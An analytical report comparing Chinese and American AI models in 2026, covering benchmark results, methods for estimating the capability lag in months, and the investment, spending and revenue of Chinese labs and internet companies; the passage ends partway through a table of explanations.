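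K3.1 Pro scored 55 overall on Artificial Analysis' index. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), no model with open weights, or about to have them, had scored so high relative to the frontier before. Moonshot had promised to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November. K3 had scored 57 in July on an earlier, easier version of the index, but it scored 44 on the October version.

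The launch also led to allegations on the social network X about paid influencers. These do not affect the test results, which came from an independent company.

Four days later, on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index, with new and harder tests. Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but K3.1 Pro dropped to 46. The gap grew from 3 points to 12 although neither model had changed. Four tests account for nearly all of it.

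| Test | Weight in the index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Contribution to the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research tasks) | 15% | 34% | 59% | 3.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 15% | 25% | 46% | 3.2 |
| HLE-Diamond (academic questions) | 10% | 37% | 68% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2, hard questions (physics) | 10% | 45% | 61% | 1.6 |

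Artificial Analysis now keeps the questions or answers secret for 60% of the index, which makes it harder for labs to train for the tests. A commentator in 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) concluded that the new version had exposed Chinese labs' habit of doing so. The results fit that conclusion, especially on Humanity's Last Exam, where K3.1 Pro trailed Opus by 9 points on the old questions and by 31 on the revised set.

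But K3.1 Pro was also weaker at science. It scored 25 points below Opus on an early version of the science test in Moonshot's own launch figures. Some of the fall comes from a change in what the index covers, because Artificial Analysis also dropped a test of office work on which K3.1 Pro had come third in the world. K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which stayed in the index.

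### The American releases of November, and MiniMax M4

American labs then pulled further ahead with new models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 65. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November with 62, and its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57. By early December Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all the top ten places, whereas Kimi K2.5 had been fifth in January.

China's December releases changed the ranking of Chinese labs but did not raise the top score. Zhipu's GLM-5.4, released on 2 December, scored 42, ten points more than GLM-5.3. MiniMax's M4, released the next day, scored 47, the same as K3.1 Pro, whose score had risen by a point since October. MiniMax's previous flagship, M3, scores 19 on the same index, according to 凤凰网's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026).

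M4 is almost the same size as K3, with 2.74 trillion parameters, of which it uses 66 billion per token. Like DeepSeek's V3.2, it refers back to only some of the earlier tokens, which saves memory and time. MiniMax also relied heavily on reinforcement learning. It used a fifth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and plans to raise the proportion to half, according to *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧* (有机大橘子, 2026).

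Of the two joint leaders, M4 did better on FrontierCode (33% to 25%) and K3.1 Pro did better on Terminal-Bench (68% to 56%). M4 costs less than half as much per task, $1.74 compared with $3.68. But low prices no longer set Chinese models apart, since GPT-6.2 Sol scores ten points higher than M4 and costs $1.01 per task.

### How Xiaomi and Meituan entered so fast

Xiaomi released its first MiMo model, with just 7 billion parameters, in April 2025. A year later, one of its models tied for the world's best open-weights model. Meituan released LongCat-Flash, with 560 billion parameters, around the start of September 2025, though some press coverage wrongly dates its entry to June 2026, about nine months later. The games developer miHoYo has also started building a large language model, according to Osawa.

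Xiaomi and Meituan could build on what DeepSeek and others had published, and hire people who had done the work before. Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's MiMo team, had worked on DeepSeek's V2. Meituan had already bought its co-founder's AI start-up. Both companies have large businesses to pay for chips, and neither needs its models to make money soon.

Staying near the top has been harder. In December, Xiaomi's newest large model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, was outside the top 20 on the Artificial Analysis index. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is far below the best models.

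### Is Moonshot or ByteDance becoming a standout lab?

Moonshot has the better claim to the lead on model quality. It took the Chinese lead on the ECI three times in six months, and has returned to first place more reliably than any other Chinese lab, but it hasn't stayed there. K3 and K3.1 Pro were both well ahead of their domestic rivals at launch. In October K3.1 Pro was 14 points ahead of the next-best open models on version 5 of Artificial Analysis' index. But MiniMax caught up 41 days after K3.1 Pro's release. The lead was already in doubt in other rankings. K3.1 Pro only tied for first on SuperCLUE in November, and its Arena score of 1,482 was behind Kimi K3's 1,488 and Qwen3.8-Max's 1,484, as IT之家 reported.

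ByteDance has far more computing power than most of its rivals. The Center for Technology & Statecraft estimated in December, in figures cited by 虎嗅网, that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips by the end of 2026, five times as much as ByteDance's Seed team and more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. That would give Seed the equivalent of about 360,000 chips, at least seven times as many as DeepSeek, which would have at most 50,000.

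ByteDance's compute has not so far given it the best model in China. 虎嗅网 lists nine Chinese models from Artificial Analysis' December ranking, and none is ByteDance's, although that may partly reflect which models Artificial Analysis tests. With that much compute, ByteDance could still pull ahead, particularly if reinforcement learning keeps improving models as much as it improved K3.

Neither company is a standout lab yet, and the tie for first place may not last long. Several of MiniMax's rivals have reportedly put off their next releases until January, and MiniMax is already working on M4.1.

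## Measuring the gap between the best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2026

On broad measures, the best Chinese models of 2026 were usually five to eight months behind the best American models on sale. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. Eleven weeks later, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 was better than V4 Pro, but much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests and from how people convert scores into months.

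### Two ways to count the months

scaling01 distinguishes between backward-looking and forward-looking capability lags. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the United States first had a model as good as China's best model today. The forward-looking lag is how long China will take to match today's best American model. Published figures are nearly always backward-looking, because a forward-looking figure requires a forecast.

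Even the backward-looking lag depends on the method. A preliminary calculation by scaling01 gave K3 a score of 155.5 on the ECI, between OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. K3 came out 5.3 months after GPT-5.3 Codex and 4.4 months after GPT-5.4 Pro. Comparing trend lines fitted to each country's best models gives a lag of 6.1 months.

The backward-looking lag also grows by a day every day until a Chinese lab releases a better model. Epoch AI therefore calculates the lag for each day and averages the results. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score and finds the last date on which the best American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4, and never fell below four months.

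Once China has matched an American model, the forward-looking lag is the time it took to do so. The table uses Epoch AI's scores except for K3, whose score is preliminary.

| American model | Released | First Chinese model to pass it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | A model from May 2024 | 14 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8 months |
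| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 8 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7 months |

In July, scaling01 also forecast when China would match Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026. The Chinese trend line reached the model's estimated score of 161 in March 2027, a delay of 11 months. If Moonshot or Zhipu continued on its own steeper trend, the delay would be a little under nine months.

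These forecasts assume that both countries carry on as before. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that it is more useful to ask how large the gap would be if American labs slowed down. Chinese labs get some of their ability from American models and chips, so they might slow down too.

### How item response theory puts models on one scale

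Epoch AI and CAISI both use item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. The model is the student and the tasks are the exam questions. Each task has a difficulty, each model has an ability, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is 50%. Nobody knows either number in advance, so a computer searches for the set of abilities and difficulties that best fits all the results. Researchers can then compare models that were given different tests, provided the tests overlap enough.

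CAISI scales its scores so that a model with a 400-point lead over another has 10 times the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, and a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

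The ECI uses a model's overall score on each benchmark rather than its results on single tasks. It gives each benchmark a slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with ability. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar ability well. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so an ECI point and a CAISI point are different sizes.

Both methods give each model a single score, which works badly when a model is strong in one field and weak in another. K3 made the web pages that Arena's voters liked best. But according to The Decoder, it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%. K3's overall score therefore depends on the mix of coding and mathematics in the tests.

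### What CAISI found

CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. In its own report, DeepSeek rated V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The six-month difference came mostly from the tests each organisation picked.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller lag. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The ECI shows the same lag. China's best score on the day of GLM-5.2's release was Qwen3.7-Max's 153.2, and GPT-5.2 Pro had taken the American frontier more than a point past that on 11 December 2025. In hacking, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

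The lag varies a great deal from test to test.

| Benchmark | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition maths) | Yes | 97% | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | Yes | 74% | 75% | 87% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking challenges) | Yes | 32% | 39% | 48% | 71% |
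| ExploitBench (turning browser flaws into attacks) | Yes | Not tested | 21% | 38% | 41% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 42% | 61% | 78% |

The maths test is too easy to separate these models, so the two software tests are more informative. GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 1.5 times V4 Pro's on the public SWE-Bench, but 4.5 times on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps secret. GLM-5.2 did no better on PortBench than V4 Pro or OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 41%.

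This is consistent with Chinese labs training their models for the public tests. But PortBench's tasks also differ in kind from those in the public tests, so its secrecy may not explain the whole difference.

### Objections to CAISI's method

In *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, an online discussion of the V4 Pro results, one commenter suggested that the private test results could mean either that DeepSeek tuned its model for public benchmarks or that the US government is reporting that American models do best on tests only the government can run. The commenter suspected that a Chinese-run evaluation could reach the opposite conclusion.

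The concern about independence is reasonable, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip export controls, and outsiders can't check PortBench. But Chinese models also did badly on tests that CAISI does not control. On abstract puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps mostly secret, V4 Pro scored 46%, Opus 4.6 63% and GPT-5.5 79%. ExploitBench is public and was made by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. CTF-Archive is also public, according to CAISI, although the commenter thought it was private.

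An evaluator can also handicap a model by running it badly. To guard against this, CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, used the developers' recommended settings, and checked that it could reproduce some of their published scores. For GLM-5.2's maths tests it used a prompt from Zhipu, without which the scores were 5 to 10% lower. It also turned off the outer safety filters on the American models when measuring ability. This is fair for comparing ability, but ordinary customers can't turn those filters off.

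Other critics complained that CAISI had left GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 out of its May comparison. This objection is more serious, because K2.6 scored higher than V4 Pro on the ECI. When V4 Pro came out, K2.6's score of 151.4 put China about five months behind by Epoch AI's method. CAISI's eight-month estimate is therefore better evidence about DeepSeek than about China as a whole.

### Six estimates for Kimi K3

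K3 received far more attention than V4 Pro, and estimates of its lag ranged from zero to six months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, was among those who thought China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Interconnects and the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought K3 was still months behind.

| Source | Main basis | K3's lag |
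|---|---|---|
| Axios | Arena rankings | None |
| Fedasiuk, in Flanders-China | Artificial Analysis' index | A couple of weeks |
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis' index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Interconnects | Overall judgement | 3 to 5 months |
| scaling01 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| thezvi | Overall judgement | At least 4 months, probably 6 |

The two estimates by scaling01 use the same method on different indexes. In July, coding and agentic tasks made up 58% of Artificial Analysis' index, and K3 was very good at both. The ECI gives more weight to difficult mathematics, at which K3 was much weaker. In the forecasts, China's trend line passes the American one in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis' index but never does on the ECI.

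Kimi K3 was also weak at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found K3 significantly below the newest American models. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

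The ECI estimate of about five months is the most useful of the six for general capability, because it covers the widest range of abilities. It may still be too low, because K3's score was preliminary and the ECI relies mainly on public benchmarks.

### Why a gap of 2.7% means little

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The figure is based on Arena scores of 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0.

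If a model is d points ahead, its expected share of users' votes is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For Opus's modest lead of 39 points, P is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.80), or about 56%, so users would prefer Opus to Seed in about 56 out of 100 comparisons.

The 2.7% lead depends on where Arena set the zero of its scale. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the lead to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would increase it to 8.4%. Users would prefer Opus 56% of the time in both cases.

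By Stanford's figures, the American lead on Arena had grown over the year. In February 2025, DeepSeek's R1 was 0.4% behind OpenAI's o1, a gap of about six points, which corresponds to a 51% win rate for o1. "Near-parity" therefore describes what Arena's users could notice in ordinary conversations.

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, measured the gap with LiveBench, a benchmark that scores models' answers to questions. The gap averaged 10 to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3% in October.

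A score based on correct answers has a meaningful zero, unlike Arena's, but the percentage gap between two models shrinks as both approach full marks. On GPQA Diamond, V4 Pro's score is 5% lower than GPT-5.5's, although it gets twice as many questions wrong. On PortBench, which is much harder, its score is 44% lower. A shrinking gap can therefore mean either that China is catching up or that the test is becoming too easy.

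### Unreleased models and the cost of a good score

American labs sometimes have a model for months before the public can use it. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited release. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum post from the spring, shows how much this can change an estimate. Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than the two-month-old Opus 4.6 on Artificial Analysis' index, so the gap seemed to be under two months. Counting Mythos, and assuming that Moonshot released K2.6 almost as soon as it was ready, the post estimates the true gap at around six months.

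That calculation mixes the two kinds of lag. K2.6 was much weaker than Mythos, so Mythos did not change how old K2.6's American equivalent was, though it did mean that China had further to go. An unreleased model affects the backward-looking lag mainly by moving its starting date. If American labs typically hold models for six weeks before release and Chinese labs for two, the true lag is about a month longer than the release dates imply.

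Epoch AI compares open and closed models, which is close to comparing China and the United States because nearly all the best open models are Chinese. It found that open models were four months behind on average from January to May 2026, but thinks the true gap may be larger because of unreleased models and tuning for public tests. Its matching rule is also generous, since it counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the scoring. Requiring a higher score outright raises the lag to six months. The gap averaged eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

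Cost also complicates the comparison, because a model can often raise its score by writing more before it answers. thezvi notes that all of K3's published scores came from its maximum-effort setting. K3.1 Pro used 150 million output tokens on Artificial Analysis' tests in October, compared with a median of 87 million for comparable models, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model cost $2.11 per task.

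V4 Pro was better value than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price. In CAISI's comparison, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. For a customer with a small budget, the Chinese lag in the spring was probably shorter than eight months. V4 Pro's value advantage had largely gone by December, with the release of GPT-6.2 Sol.

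### Estimates from autumn 2026

In September, a Mozilla report estimated that Chinese open models were four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Kimi K3.1 Pro then seemed to cut the lag to under two months, because it scored higher on the October version of Artificial Analysis' index than GPT-6 Astra, which was less than two months old. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, took the result as evidence that Chinese labs could still advance after American companies had tightened their defences against distillation. But K3.1 Pro did much worse on the harder version of the index, so the apparent lag of under two months is unreliable.

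EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) cites another new measure, the Progress Index, on which K3.1 Pro reached the level of an American closed model after 93 days. The article does not name the American model, so the figure is hard to interpret.

Hacking tests provide better evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new simulated networks. That is a lag of about four months, and the institute concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Neither model completed the hardest network.

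The American releases of November barely changed K3.1 Pro's backward-looking lag, because it still equalled the same older American model. But the difference between the best American and Chinese scores on Artificial Analysis' index grew from 12 points in late October to 18 in early December. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation.

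## Investment and revenue in 2026

Chinese labs have much less money than American ones, and more of it comes from inside large companies. OpenAI and Anthropic raise huge sums from outside investors and rent most of their computers from cloud companies. In China, the largest budgets belong to internet companies that fund their own models with revenue from advertising, games and shopping. Moonshot and DeepSeek also raised billions of dollars in 2026, but Chinese start-ups still earn far less than their American rivals.

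### What the internet companies spend

Capital expenditure is spending on assets that last for years. For these companies, it is now mostly spending on data centres and chips, only some of which are for AI labs.

| Company | 2025 | 2026 | What the 2026 figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | $25 billion | $59 to $74 billion | Reported plan for the year |
| Alibaba | $18 billion | $17 billion | Results, April to September |
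| Tencent | $12 billion | $24 billion | Results, January to September |
| Baidu | – | $3 billion | Results, April to September |
| Amazon | Over $130 billion | $200 billion | Company forecast for the year |
| Alphabet (Google) | $94 billion | $185 billion | Company forecast for the year |
| Meta | $75 billion | $115 to $135 billion | Company forecast for the year |

The ByteDance plan and the American forecasts come from Asia Tech Review's *ByteDance hikes its AI spending to $70 billion in 2026* (2026), and most of the other 2025 figures come from Gordon's *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (2026). The figures for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are converted at 6.8 yuan to the dollar. The American forecasts date from the spring and may be too low, because by September the expected total for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft was up to $725 billion, according to 鞭牛士's *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款*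 (2026).

The credit-rating agency Moody's expects the leading Chinese technology companies to spend about $140 billion in 2026, up from $65 billion in 2025. It expects the six largest US hyperscalers to spend more than $785 billion, or 5.6 times as much. The figures appear in Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. Land, construction and cooling cost less in China, and local governments offer subsidies and tax breaks, so a dollar buys more data centre there, but not more of the best chips.

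If ByteDance does spend $70 billion, it will account for half of Moody's total for China. Amazon's $200 billion is about a quarter of its total for the United States. By this measure, ByteDance stands out more among Chinese companies than any American company does among American ones.

But ByteDance is private and publishes no accounts, so the $70 billion is only a reported plan, and the reports have changed quickly. Late in 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company expected to spend $23 billion on AI infrastructure. In early May 2026, sources said it had raised its budget for the year by at least 25% and would spend a larger share on Chinese chips (Feng, 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). Later that month, Bloomberg reported the $70 billion plan, with perhaps $100 billion to follow in 2027.

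### Where that money comes from

ByteDance earned about $50 billion in profit in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it earned $20 billion, slightly less than a year earlier, although its revenue grew by around 30% (The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*). At that pace, a year's profit would not cover $70 billion of capital expenditure. In September the company was arranging a bank loan of $29.6 billion, after first asking for $20 billion. It said only that the money was for general corporate use.

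Tencent's spending jumped later and faster. Its capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was 81.4 billion yuan ($12 billion), more than in all of 2025, according to its results announcement. At the end of September it owed 14 billion yuan more than it had in cash, whereas a year earlier it had 102 billion yuan more in cash than it owed.

Tencent's free cash flow, the money left from running the business after paying for investments, was minus 69.1 billion yuan ($10 billion) for the quarter, partly because the company had paid in advance for a large amount of computing power (李, *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？*, 2026). Tencent's managers expect cash spending to stay near its peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026).

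Tencent can afford its AI spending because its other businesses are profitable. Its adjusted operating profit for the quarter was 68.1 billion yuan. Without its new AI products, which include the Hy models and the office assistant WorkBuddy, it would have been 83.3 billion, or about 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) higher.

Alibaba reported in its annual results that its free cash flow was minus 46.6 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, down from plus 73.9 billion the year before. Another 79 billion yuan flowed out in the next two quarters. The company still held 474.5 billion yuan ($70 billion) in cash and liquid investments at the end of June. In August it sold HK$80 billion ($10 billion) of new shares to pay for AI, its first such sale since it listed in Hong Kong.

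In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan over three years. It has since spent most of that, though some of the increase in spending reflects higher prices for chip components. In November its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that Alibaba might lower its long-term targets for computing capacity and investment because governments were changing their rules on access to chips (饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). Chip supply may now limit Alibaba's investment more than money does.

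Baidu is in a weaker position. Its advertising revenue fell by 22% in the third quarter, and its capital expenditure fell from 11.4 billion yuan in the second quarter to 7.3 billion in the third. Its free cash flow was minus 4.7 billion yuan. 凤凰网财经 reported that Baidu's Hong Kong shares closed at their lowest price in five years the day after it published these results.

### Why Stanford's figures make the gap look larger

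Stanford's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures count money that investors put into private companies. They leave out what established companies spend from their own budgets, which is how Chinese labs get most of their money. The Chinese figure therefore excludes spending on Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Seed, and DeepSeek, which High-Flyer was still funding in 2025.

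Stanford's figures for private investment leave out companies' own budgets, which understates China's spending proportionally more than America's. Moody's put Chinese technology companies' capital expenditure in 2025 at five times Stanford's figure for the whole country. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $300 billion that year, roughly as much as all the American private investment that Stanford counted. Stanford's figure for China also captures little of the money from state-backed funds, which is partly why it was so low. The money from Zhipu's and MiniMax's stock market listings will not count as private investment in 2026 either.

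The 5.6 to 1 ratio in planned capital expenditure is therefore a better guide to the two countries' resources than the 23 to 1 ratio. Adding capital expenditure to the money start-ups raise would count some spending twice, because start-ups use much of that money to rent computers that the cloud companies have already paid for.

For start-ups alone, though, the Stanford figures show a real difference. Many foreign investors avoid Chinese start-ups because of Beijing's regulation of technology companies and pressure from Washington. Gordon notes that Moonshot's investors are mostly based in China, while Anthropic's include Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and large American investment firms.

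### What the start-ups have raised

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which gave the public its first detailed look at the finances of Chinese AI labs. Zhipu had about 2.3 billion yuan ($340 million) in cash at the end of 2025 and raised about 4 billion yuan ($590 million) from the listing. It plans to raise another 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, according to 未尽研究's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026).

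Moonshot remained private and raised far more, about $7.5 billion between January and August. Its valuation rose from $10 billion in a January round to $18 billion by April and about $50 billion by August.

In 2026, DeepSeek raised outside money for the first time, two years after Liang Wenfeng said money had never been its problem. The first round brought in about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), and by August DeepSeek was seeking about as much again while preparing for a stock market listing. Peng later put the amount raised at more than $12 billion. According to widely shared notes from a meeting with investors, Liang said he hoped to spend the money within half a year, if possible.

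| Company | Main funds raised in 2026 | Valuation | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $7.4 billion in its first round | $71 billion (August) | No published accounts |
| Zhipu | $0.6 billion from its Hong Kong listing | $67 billion (August) | $105 million in 2025 |
| Moonshot | $7.5 billion by August | $50 billion (August) | No published accounts |
| MiniMax | Hong Kong listing | $15 billion (August) | $79 million in 2025 |
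| OpenAI | $122 billion (March) | $852 billion (March) | About $2 billion a month in March |
| Anthropic | $30 billion (February) | $380 billion (February) | About $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |

Anthropic's February round alone was twice as large as everything Moonshot and DeepSeek had raised by August.

### How much went to the top two labs

In 2025 OpenAI raised about $40 billion, and Anthropic raised $16.5 billion in two rounds. Together they took about a fifth of American private investment in AI:

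(40 + 16.5) ÷ 285.9 = 20%

Chinese funding was more spread out. Moonshot raised about $500 million at the end of the year, one of the largest rounds for a Chinese lab in 2025. Even if a second lab had raised as much, the top two would have taken only 8% of the national total:

(0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 12.4 = 8%

By August, Moonshot and DeepSeek had together raised about $15 billion in 2026, more than all the Chinese private AI investment that Stanford counted for 2025. There is no national total for 2026 yet. If all other AI companies in each country raise as much in 2026 as they did in 2025, the top two would have about 57% of the total in China and 40% in the United States. Any later rounds by OpenAI or Anthropic would increase the top two's share in the United States.

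Chinese investors may now be concentrating their money on a few labs, as American investors did earlier. But the two labs they chose have similar valuations, and ByteDance plans to spend more than four times as much in 2026 as the two had raised by August.

### Valuation and revenue

Investors pay far more for each dollar of revenue at Zhipu than at Anthropic. Zhipu's August valuation of $67 billion was about 640 times its 2025 revenue. At times in July, the company was worth more than HK$1 trillion ($128 billion), or about 1,200 times its 2025 revenue, according to figures in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026).

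Those multiples exaggerate the difference, because Zhipu has grown quickly since 2025. Fast-growing companies usually report annualised revenue instead, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Anthropic raised money in February at a valuation of $380 billion, 27 times its annualised revenue of $14 billion.

Zhipu's annualised revenue is uncertain. 未尽研究 estimated in August that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot together had annualised revenue of slightly more than $2 billion. Even if Zhipu had earned all of it, its valuation would have been about 33 times its revenue, a higher multiple than Anthropic's. The multiple for the three companies together was 94.

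A high multiple can be reasonable for a company that is growing fast enough. But at a conference in June, technology executives and investors warned that Chinese AI companies looked increasingly overvalued (Shen, 2026, *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*).

### Checking the 50-to-1 revenue gap

未尽研究 compared the three Chinese start-ups' $2 billion in revenue with more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The American figure is plausible. Anthropic's $9.9 billion computing bill for the third quarter was 58% of its revenue, so its revenue was about $17 billion, or an annual rate of $68 billion. OpenAI would have needed an annual rate of $32 billion for the two to reach $100 billion, and it was already at $24 billion in March.

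The Chinese figure is much harder to check because it rests partly on market rumours and only one of the three companies, Zhipu, publishes accounts. Zhipu's revenue more than doubled in 2025 but reached only $105 million, so $2 billion for the three companies implies very fast growth since then. Even if the estimate were too low by half, the two American companies would earn 25 times as much.

The three start-ups may also earn less than Alibaba's AI division. Alibaba's AI lab and Qwen apps had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, or about $2.6 billion at an annual rate. They lost 10.5 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) that quarter, more than twice what Zhipu lost in all of 2025. Alibaba could cover that loss from its other businesses, which a start-up cannot do.

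### Can the start-ups pay for the next models?

A rough calculation suggests that the best-funded start-ups can afford at least one more generation of models. Kimi K3 probably took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. At the speed each chip reached in DeepSeek's V3 run, that would take 18 million chip hours, or $36 million at the same rental price of $2 an hour. A model with three times as many active parameters, trained on three times as much text, would need nine times as many operations and cost about $320 million to train. If the final run is a fifth of the computing needed to develop a model, the total computing bill would be about $1.6 billion.

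Moonshot has raised more than four times that amount. The estimate leaves out salaries and the cost of serving customers, and chips in China may cost more than $2 an hour. Moonshot and DeepSeek could still afford the next training run, but it would be much harder for MiniMax, which had an adjusted loss of $250 million in 2025.

Chinese labs would struggle to pay for as much computing power as the American labs have. DeepSeek and Zhipu are each building gigawatt-scale data centres, according to 未尽研究. Going by OpenAI's fleet, a gigawatt supports about 900,000 H100-equivalents. Renting that many would cost about $16 billion a year, so DeepSeek's first funding round would pay for less than six months. The three start-ups' combined revenue of $2 billion would cover the rent on about 114,000 for a year, roughly 7% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

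Costs at the frontier are also rising by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At that rate, a $1.6 billion development budget would grow to between $6 billion and $20 billion in two years. By then, the start-ups would need much higher revenue or another series of very large funding rounds.

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors too, but their revenue now pays for a large part of their computing. The Chinese start-ups have less protection if investors lose interest, which can happen suddenly. Zhipu's shares rose more than 1,100% between its listing in January and mid-July, then fell 40% in two days because Moonshot had released Kimi K3.

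## Why no Chinese lab has pulled ahead

People often conflate the question of why Chinese labs trail American ones with the question of why no Chinese lab leads the others. A problem that slows every Chinese lab, such as US export controls, can explain why they all trail, but it doesn't by itself stop one of them from pulling ahead of the rest. When researchers move between Chinese labs, by contrast, the labs become more alike without China as a whole falling further behind.

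Of the five main explanations analysts have offered, the chip shortage best explains the gap with the United States, and the movement of ideas and people best explains why China has no clear leader.

| Explanation | Why China trails | Why no lab leads within China |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce and divided chips | Strong | Partial: ByteDance has the most compute of the labs but not the best model |
| Weak demand for paid software | Partial | Partial: applies to start-ups, not to internet companies |
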